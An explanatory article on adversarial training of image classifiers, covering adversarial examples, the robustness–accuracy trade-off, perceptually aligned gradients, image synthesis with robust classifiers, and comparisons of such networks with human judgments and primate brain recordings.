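# Are adversarially robust vision models more humanlike? Evidence from gradients, generated images and brain recordings

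## What adversarial training is and what "humanlike" could mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of numbers, and returns one label, such as "golden retriever" or "race car", from a fixed list. Since 2012 the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) until the network labels its training photographs correctly. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's accuracy is the share of photographs not used in training that it labels correctly.

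Neuroscientists adopted these networks as models of vision, and at first, engineers' improvements in accuracy also made the networks better models of the brain. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reported that the best networks matched inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, at distinguishing object categories, and predicted the responses of its neurons better than earlier models did. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) later found that beyond roughly 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks predict those responses less well.

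One candidate for the missing ingredient is robustness. In the narrow technical sense used here, a classifier is robust if it keeps its answer even when someone makes the small change to the image that is most likely to fool it. Ordinary classifiers fail this test badly, while people appear not to. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothesis from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues that if training forces a network to ignore the signals people ignore, its remaining features should be closer to the ones people use. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) lists adversarial training among the approaches to try now that making networks bigger no longer improves their match to the brain.

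The puzzle bears on a wider argument about whether AI systems come to share human concepts as they grow more capable. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) argues that they do. Across its vision models, ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the brain correlated at r = 0.53. The paper interprets this as convergent evolution, in which optimising for performance produces brain-like representations even though nobody built biology into the models. Linsley and colleagues conclude instead that today's best networks reach human accuracy through visual strategies different from ours. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a correlation across a whole collection of models can be positive even if the trend has reversed among the best ones. If capability alone produces shared concepts, more scaling should deliver them. If they depend on robustness, developers have to train for it and accept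 the trade-offs. If neither is enough, a high test score is weak evidence that a system categorises the world as people do.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible pattern to it. They found the pattern by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same pattern could also fool a second network trained on different images. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Salman and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a pig that a standard ImageNet network labels "airliner" after a change nobody can see.

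Making one is cheap. Training a network already requires a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would most quickly change that loss. The same calculation works for the pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

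$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the images made by this "fast gradient sign method", with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Their explanation is that networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose the score for "pig" were a weighted sum of the pixel values. Moving each value by ε against the sign of its weight would lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each change has a tiny effect, but a colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the effects all add up in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are about equally large, its typical effect is about 388 (√150,528) times smaller. This is why a network can still classify an image correctly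 under heavy random noise but fail when a faint, carefully chosen pattern is added.

People pass this test partly because researchers set ε low enough that people don't notice the change. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) also cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's caution that biological visual systems may have adversarial weaknesses too. These weaknesses could stay hidden because experimenters cannot easily target an individual person the way they target a network.

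### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the worst-case images into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small over pairs of images and labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the robust version as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

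The inner problem is to find, for each image x, the perturbation δ, no larger than the budget ε, that maximizes the loss. The outer problem is to choose weights that minimize the average of these worst losses over the data D. With ε = 0, no perturbation is allowed, and this is ordinary training. A robust model is one trained this way with a positive ε, and a standard model is one of the same kind trained in the ordinary way.

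Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each training step approximates it:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, and start each one from a random point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move the image a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the image now lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed point. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value, this just means clipping every change to between −ε and +ε.
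4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a handful of times.
5. Hold the altered images fixed, and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

Steps 2 to 4 go by the name of projected gradient descent (descent, confusingly, because it descends on the negative of the loss). For a limit on each pixel value, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

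where Π is the move back into the budget around the original x. Step 5 is an ordinary weight update in every respect except the images that go into it. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives it as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big)$$

with N images in the batch, η the learning rate, f the network and δ* the perturbation that the inner search found.

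On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used 7 inner steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used 3 steps, each two-thirds of the budget. In both cases the steps add up to well over the budget, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed range and then move along it. With K inner steps, training can take K + 1 times as long as standard training.

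Step 5 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain smoothness conditions, where the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst-case point. Deep networks violate those conditions, and the inner search finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments instead. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got nearly the same loss every time, which suggests that much worse perturbations are at least hard to find by following gradients. The worst-case loss also fell steadily during training.

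An inner search that uses less compute can fail outright. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method at large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow family of images that the method makes but had no resistance to the multi-step search. Small networks trained against the multi-step search sometimes assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training would have produced a working classifier.

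Robust accuracy, the share of adversarially perturbed images that a model still labels correctly, depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches for perturbations that fool the model. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly against the one-step method, 50.0% against 7 steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against 20. A published robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

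The formula rewards a model for giving each training photograph's label to all images in a small neighbourhood around it. Nothing in the formula refers to people, so any resemblance to human vision would have to be a side effect. Reznik and colleagues stress that the objective gives no direct guidance about images outside those neighbourhoods.

### How small is small?

A perturbation budget means little without a measure of the change, and the two most common measures are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

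The most common ImageNet budget is an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 1.6% of the range from black to white. Changing every value in a 224×224×3 image by the full 4/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of only √3, or about 1.73. This smaller change still exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, because each of the three values moves by about 64 times the limit.

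The other common choice is an ℓ2 budget of 3, which is enough to turn at most three pixels from black to white, or to shift every value in the image by about 2/255. The ℓ∞ budget allows faint changes across the whole image that this ℓ2 budget forbids, while the ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Two models that both count as robust may therefore have learned to ignore quite different changes.

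Test budgets vary even more than training budgets. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared 40 networks using an ℓ∞ limit of 1/1020, a sixteenth of the common training budget of 4/255. They used a small limit because larger perturbations reduce most networks to chance accuracy, which makes them impossible to compare. However, a robustness score at 1/1020 measures a different quantity from a score at 4/255.

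### What robustness costs

Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy, meaning they label fewer unaltered photographs correctly. Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, at a range of budgets and measured its clean accuracy.

| Training budget for ResNet-50 | Clean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 75.80% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 73.16% |
| ℓ2, ε = 1 | 70.43% |
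| ℓ2, ε = 3 | 62.83% |
| ℓ2, ε = 5 | 56.13% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 72.05% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 63.86% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 54.53% |

The two common budgets lower accuracy by 12 or 13 percentage points. A toy case from the same paper shows where some of the loss comes from. Two classes of image differ in only one pixel, by less than ε. A standard model can separate them perfectly, but a robust model can't, because a permitted perturbation turns one class into the other. Real photographs presumably contain many faint cues of this sort, and adversarial training stops the model from using them.

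Larger networks lose less accuracy from adversarial training. A ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide lost about 8 points at ℓ2 = 3, from 77.91% to 69.67%. The best of the recent robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested, a large transformer called Swin-L, labels 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under a strong attack at 4/255. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the standard ResNet-50 in the table.

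Lower accuracy on ImageNet doesn't necessarily mean worse features. Salman and colleagues kept their trained networks fixed except for the final layer, which they replaced and trained on new tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the robust networks reached 81.16% accuracy and the standard ones 60.08%. The gap was much narrower on several other datasets, but the robust networks at least matched the standard ones on all twelve. These results don't show that the features are humanlike, but they do show that ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully measure how good a model's features are.

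### Comparing a network with a brain

The brain comparisons focus mainly on the ventral stream, the pathway primates use to recognise objects. Signals from the eyes reach primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, then pass through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 neurons respond to simple local structure, such as an edge at a particular angle or stripes of a particular width. Later stages respond to increasingly complex features, and in IT, patterns of activity distinguish object categories even when an object's position, pose and background change. Most of the detailed recordings come from electrodes in macaque monkeys, and the samples are small. The tests that Gokce and Schrimpf took from Brain-Score, a public benchmark for models of vision, use 88 electrodes for V4 and 168 for IT.

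An encoding model uses a classifier's internal activity to predict how neurons respond to images. Kong and colleagues worked with V1 recordings from two macaques that had viewed thousands of images for 60 milliseconds each, and kept 166 neurons. They ran the same images through a network, took the activity of one layer and compressed it to at most 1,000 numbers per image. On 75% of the images, they fitted a linear map from these numbers to each neuron's response. They then used the map to predict responses to the remaining 25%. The correlation between the predicted and recorded responses is the model's neural predictivity. They repeated the procedure over 20 random splits of the images and over many layers, and took the best-scoring layer as the network's counterpart to V1. Fitting changes only the map, so a good score depends on features the network already had. But a good score is weaker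 evidence than it sounds, because a linear map can select and reweight whichever features are useful. Critics have long complained that this lets very different networks score alike. A common alternative, representational similarity analysis, fits no map. It tests whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain.

No model can score a perfect 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation. Kong and colleagues estimated each neuron's reliability by correlating its responses across repeated showings, then divided the model's correlation by the square root of that reliability. The median reliability was 0.428, so for a typical neuron even a perfect model would correlate with the recordings at only about 0.65, and a raw correlation of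 0.40 becomes 0.61 after correction. People's choices also vary, so Reznik and colleagues estimated a ceiling for them by having ten people choose between two labels for each image. The majority vote of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85.9% of the time, which gives a lower bound on the ceiling. Adding the person's own vote raised this to 88.1%, which is an upper bound because the prediction then includes the choice being predicted. Models can also be compared with how well one brain predicts another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) did this for 47 models, using brain scans of ten people watching short videos. With fitted linear maps, the best models equalled or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every region, but with representational similarity analysis they did not. A model that reaches the ceiling on one measure may therefore fall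 well short of it on another.

### Six meanings of "humanlike"

Claims that robust models are more humanlike rest on at least six kinds of test:

- Gradients: the input gradient is the direction in which changing the pixels would most quickly change a model's output. Drawn as a picture, it may look like static, or people may recognise features of the object in it. In the second case researchers speak of perceptually aligned gradients.
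- Invariances: do the changes that leave the model's activity untouched also leave human recognition untouched? Experimenters test this with model metamers, synthetic images that produce nearly the same activity in a model layer as a natural photograph does.
- Category judgments: does the model choose the label that people choose? The severest version uses controversial stimuli, images optimised so that two models confidently disagree.
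- Errors: do the model and people go wrong on the same images? Raw agreement misleads here. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time, with no connection between their mistakes, still agree on 82% of images about whether they got it right.
- Neural prediction: how well does an encoding model built on the network predict recorded responses to new images?
- Neural control: can researchers use the model to design an image that drives a neuron in a chosen way, and does the real neuron comply?

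A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, partly because the tests use different images. A network can predict a neuron's responses to photographs very well but predict poorly on synthetic images unlike any in the fitting data. Successful control also doesn't show that a model and a brain share the same categories. Reznik and colleagues point out that an image designed on a model can have its intended effect on a brain even when the two correspond only in part and have different category boundaries.

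*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such tests agree. For 80 models with complete scores on 69 measures of similarity to humans or monkeys, the average correlation between measures was 0.198. Similarity between the image regions that people and models rely on did not correlate significantly with any other measure it was compared with. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the measures, and the paper's conclusion that humanlikeness has several dimensions assumes that the measures are sound. Either way, a model can rank high overall and much lower on one kind of measure. Brain-Score ranked models by the plain average of a neural and a behavioural score, and the behavioural scores dominated the ranking because they run higher and vary more. The two top-ranked models came 71st and 75th on the neural score.

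## What the gradients and generated images of robust models look like

Much of the early evidence that robust models are more humanlike came from displaying their input gradients as pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did this for standard and robust classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Restricted ImageNet, which merges many ImageNet categories into nine broad animal classes such as dog, bird and insect. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients, but made no other changes. The robust models' gradients followed the edges and other visible features of the object, while the standard models' gradients looked like static.

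A gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change, so they also tested large ones. They repeatedly changed a test photograph in the direction that raised the model's loss, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40 on Restricted ImageNet, compared with a limit of 1 during robust training. A distance of 40 is enough to shift every value in a 224×224 colour image by about 10% of the range from black to white, which people can easily see. The result for a standard model looked like the original photograph with noise on top, while the result for a robust model often looked like an animal of a different class.

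Some models resist gradient-based attacks only because their gradients give the attacker no useful direction. This result is also evidence against that explanation for these robust models, since following their gradients did lead to other classes once large enough perturbations were allowed.

### Making images with one classifier

If following the gradient turns a dog into a bird, it might also turn a blur into a bird. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 3. To make an image of a chosen class, they used the following procedure:

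1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training photographs of the class. This records the average image and how the pixel values vary together. Draw a random sample from it as the starting image, or seed. For ImageNet, they shrank the photographs fourfold before fitting and enlarged the sample afterwards.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen class with respect to the pixels, and move the image an ℓ2 distance of 1 in the direction that lowers the loss. This raises the model's confidence in the class.
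3. If the image is now more than 40 from the seed, project it back to the nearest point within that distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken 60 steps.

In symbols, the search looks for

$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x',y), \qquad x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

where y is the chosen class, x₀ the seed, and μ and Σ the mean and covariance of that class's photographs. This is the same kind of search that adversarial training runs on each image, except that it lowers the loss for a chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. There is no second network to generate the images and no penalty for looking unnatural. The seed supplies a rough layout of colours, and the classifier's gradient has to supply the rest.

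Santurkar and colleagues used the same procedure, with small changes, for several other tasks. To fill in a missing patch, they raised the score of the photograph's true class while penalising changes outside the patch. To sharpen a low-resolution image, they enlarged it crudely and then raised the score of its class while allowing only small changes to the enlarged image. They turned rough sketches of animals into realistic-looking pictures, and they painted features such as grass or sky onto part of a photograph by raising the activity of a single unit in the network. To turn horses into zebras, apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones, they trained a separate two-class robust model on each pair.

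Some of the numerical gains were small. When enlarging Restricted ImageNet photographs eightfold, the method scored 21.53 on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel-by-pixel accuracy, compared with 21.30 for ordinary bicubic interpolation. Some filled-in patches were plausible but differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong.

The generated images scored well on one standard measure of image quality and poorly on another. Both measures use Inception, a separate image classifier. The Inception Score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the collection. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the classifier's internal features on generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN was a leading dedicated image generator at the time.

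| Source of images | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | – | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 | 9.22 |
| One robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 | 7.5 |

Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often carry over to other networks. Inception therefore tends to label them very confidently too, which inflates the Inception Score. FID is the fairer measure here, and the robust classifier was far behind on it. However, the classifier had not been trained to generate images, and it labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

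### Looking inside the representation

The class score is the last thing a classifier computes. The layer just before it holds a list of numbers, the representation, from which the network calculates all its class scores. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, asked what a person would see in images that share a representation. They took a source photograph and a target photograph, and adjusted the source's pixels until its representation nearly matched the target's:

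$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

Here R is the representation, x₁ the source and x₂ the target. With a standard network, the adjusted image still looked like the source, even though its representation almost exactly matched the target's. With a robust network, the adjusted image came to look like the target, even when the source was random noise or the target came from a class the network had never trained on.

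Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this follows trivially from robustness, which prevents small image changes from moving the representation very far. They limited how far the image could move from the source, and the robust network's representation stayed well away from the target's until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. The effect of training therefore reached far beyond the small neighbourhoods that the training objective covers. Experiments with model metamers, which are made in much the same way, can test whether people recognise such matched images.

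The same paper used feature visualization, which optimises an image to activate one chosen unit as strongly as possible. For units in a standard network's representation, plain optimisation usually produces an image that looks meaningless. Researchers have therefore added priors, or assumptions about what images look like, by shifting and rotating the image at random during the search, restricting the search to images that a generator can produce, or smoothing the result. These methods make better pictures, but it's hard to tell which parts come from the model and which from the prior. In robust networks, plain optimisation consistently produced the same recognisable feature for a given unit, whether it started from noise or from unrelated photographs. This feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Raising one unit's activity added stripes to whatever animal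 was in the photograph, and raising another's gave the animal red limbs.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, show that a good prior can produce coherent images without adversarial training. They used CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Optimising the pixels directly to match a caption gave noise. They then wrote the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from 1×1 to 224×224, and optimised all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. After 100 steps this produced recognisable volcanic eruptions and winter streets. Random shifts, noise and an ensemble of three CLIP models did not produce a coherent image without the layers.

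A prior about resolution contains no information about volcanoes, so that information must have come from CLIP. A standard network can therefore contain a good deal of information about what things look like even when its raw gradient looks like static. The early contrast between robust and standard models partly reflects how easily a simple search can extract this information.

### How much robustness does it take?

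Adversarial training isn't the only way to make a robust classifier. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and averages the results:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+\epsilon)\,]$$

Here f is an ordinary network, usually one trained on noisy images, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A small change to x barely alters the distribution of noisy copies around it, so the average can't change much. The prediction therefore provably stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of x, a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. In practice the average has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

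Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 using noise with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white (σ = 0.5). They then repeated the image synthesis of Santurkar and colleagues, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images again resembled the chosen classes, but often weren't coherent as a whole. One image of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered parts of the object around the image. The averaging itself may explain some of the resemblance, since it partly cancels out the static in individual gradients.

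*Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) extended the finding from classifiers to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Adversarially trained versions could plausibly fill in missing parts of photographs, even though they were rather poor at segmentation. The best of them scored 32.2 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, compared with 60.5 for the standard network.

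Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* that aligned gradients come with surprisingly little robustness, although the earlier results had suggested that they come with robustness in general. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at four ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each one with 10 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
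|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The model trained at 1/255 lost no clean accuracy and failed almost completely against an attack at 8/255. Yet its gradients already aligned with the object in the photograph, and large perturbations of its input images turned cats into dogs and trucks into cars. *MAGIC* (2022) later used this property to generate images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against small perturbations so that it stays accurate.

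Aggarwal and colleagues also used a measure that didn't depend on subjective impressions of images. They used networks trained to recognise bird species to draw a box around the bird in each photograph, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with one a person had drawn. The standard network located 60.37% of the birds, compared with 77.93% for the network trained at the smallest budget, 0.5, and 69.93% for the one trained at a budget of 2.

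Most of the visible change in gradients comes with the first small amount of adversarial training, and further training worsened results on the bird test. If robustness directly produced aligned gradients, they should have improved steadily as robustness increased. Recognisable gradients are therefore poor evidence that a model is robust, and they don't show whether very robust models are more humanlike than slightly robust ones.

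### Robust classifiers as generators today

Plain robust classifiers still generate worse images than dedicated generative systems. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an FID of 173.53 on CIFAR-10 for a version of their system that used only adversarial training. That run collapsed at epoch 41, so the result may understate what adversarial training can do.

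Their explanation uses a quantity called energy. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and researchers can treat the sum of the exponentials of these scores as an estimate, up to a constant factor, of how probable the image itself is. The energy is the negative logarithm of this sum, so realistic images should have low energy. Adversarial training brings the energies of perturbed photographs close to those of the originals, with an average gap of 1.46, compared with 10.18 for a standard model. But it does nothing to match the energies of generated images to those of photographs. Jiang and colleagues added training terms for original, perturbed and generated images. Their best model reached an FID of 27.42 while classifying 90.39% of clean images correctly and 66.30% under a strong suite of attacks. An earlier hybrid with much weaker robustness generated better images, with an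 FID of 17.38.

One of their comparisons is also relevant to the 2019 results. WEAT, an adversarially trained classifier from earlier work by Mirza and colleagues, scored an FID of 30.74 with one method of choosing the starting images and 177.92 with another. The classifier was the same in both cases, so its accuracy and robustness were too. The starting images evidently contribute a lot to how realistic the final image looks.

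Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, go further in combining classification and generation. They describe first training a robust classifier, then continuing to train it with an added generative loss. For this loss, projected gradient descent produces contrasting images, and the network learns to tell them from real photographs. A third-party summary of the paper gives an FID of 3.29 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. That would be better than BigGAN's 7.4 in 2019 and far better than the original robust classifier's 36.0, though differences in resolution make the comparison rough. Dedicated generators have also improved. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 for a system that produces an image in a single pass.

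Robust classifiers have narrowed the gap mostly because researchers now train them to generate images. The newer results show that one network can both classify robustly and generate well, but they provide much less evidence about what robustness alone does to a model's features, which was the interesting part of the 2019 experiments.

Researchers also use robust classifiers to steer other generators. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, and a classifier's gradient can nudge each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier gave better images than a standard one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains its guiding classifier adversarially. It cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without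 affecting its loss or accuracy. If so, a gradient that looks like static doesn't prove that a standard model relies on meaningless features.

### The limits of inspection

Researchers made most of the early judgments themselves, by eye. Random selection reduces the worry about cherry-picking. Tsipras and colleagues supplemented their chosen examples with the gradients of ten randomly chosen images per dataset, and Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly selected results throughout. But neither team had people name or rate the pictures without knowing which model had produced them. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory".

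Better ratings would not by themselves show that robust models are more humanlike. A recognisable picture of a bird shows that the model's bird score is sensitive to birdlike features. It doesn't show which other images the model would classify as birds, or whether it distinguishes birds from other animals as people do. The ImageNet model of Santurkar and colleagues could generate convincing images of objects, yet it mislabelled more than half of the real photographs it was given.

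When they trained the two-class horse and zebra model with an ℓ∞ budget instead of an ℓ2 one, they could not turn a zebra into a horse, apparently because the model associated horses with blue sky. The picture exposed that problem, but a model could just as easily respond to both stripes and a background cue that the search never used, and then the pictures would look fine.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines the set one would ideally inspect, which is all possible images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. For robust networks, this set leaves out many real photographs, because these networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 images they label correctly. Image synthesis covers a tiny part of the set, and it starts from seeds that already resemble the class. When Reznik and colleagues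 instead searched for natural-looking images on which two robust models confidently disagreed, people labelled the images consistently, but the individual models mostly matched those labels no better than chance.

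## Why robustness changes a model's gradients

Adversarially trained networks have gradients that people can recognise, although nothing in the training directly encourages this. One explanation is that adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that are informative but too faint for people to see. Another is that it flattens the network's response in directions that lead away from realistic images. Both explanations involve people mainly through the choice of perturbation budget, which matters a great deal.

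### One strong cue and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues illustrated the role of cues with a task simple enough to work out by hand. Each "image" has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature, x₁, matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it predicts the right label only about 51% of the time.

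Averaging the 10,000 weak features shrinks the noise by a factor of √10,000, or 100. The average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which gives an accuracy of about 99.9%. A classifier trained only for accuracy therefore does better with the weak features than with the strong one.

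Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by that amount against the label moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under any attack that changes features by less than 1.

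Both classifiers compute a weighted sum, and the gradient of a weighted sum is just its list of weights:

$$\nabla_x f_{\text{average}}=\Big(0,\tfrac{1}{10{,}000},\dots,\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)\qquad\quad \nabla_x f_{\text{strong}}=(1,0,\dots,0)$$

If we draw the gradients as pictures, the accurate classifier's is spread thinly over 10,000 places and is blank at the one cue a person could see, while the robust classifier's is a single bright spot on that cue. In photographs, the faint cues presumably point in many different directions, so the accurate classifier's gradient would look like static.

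No classifier can avoid this trade-off. When an attack changes a +1 image whose strong feature is correct, the strong feature still indicates +1, but the weak features now look like those of a −1 image. An unattacked −1 image whose strong feature is wrong looks the same, so a classifier that labels the unattacked image correctly must mislabel the attacked one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) under attack. This limit is 19δ here, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

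They also looked for the same pattern in real images, using linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the trade-off is intrinsic to image classification. It argues that near-identical images from different classes are too rare to appear in the usual test sets, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on those sets. If so, robust models lose accuracy because of flaws in current training methods. This objection has little effect on the explanation of gradients because, as Tsipras and colleagues point out, networks may still rely on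 brittle features even if a perfect classifier exists.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacked inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples under its own definition. The objection is understandable, because an observer who knew the exact distribution and saw a typical attacked input would favour the wrong label at odds of about 3.5 million to 1. The 10,000 weak features outweigh the one strong feature, so for that observer the attack has changed the class. Calling the classifier "fooled" assumes that a shift of 0.06 is too small to matter, which is a human judgment rather than something derived from the data.

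### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this picture into general definitions. A feature is any function f that converts an image into a number, scaled so that it averages 0 with a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ:

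$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. In the toy task, the strong feature's usefulness falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack, while that of the rescaled average of the weak features falls from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training depends only on each feature's usefulness without an attack.

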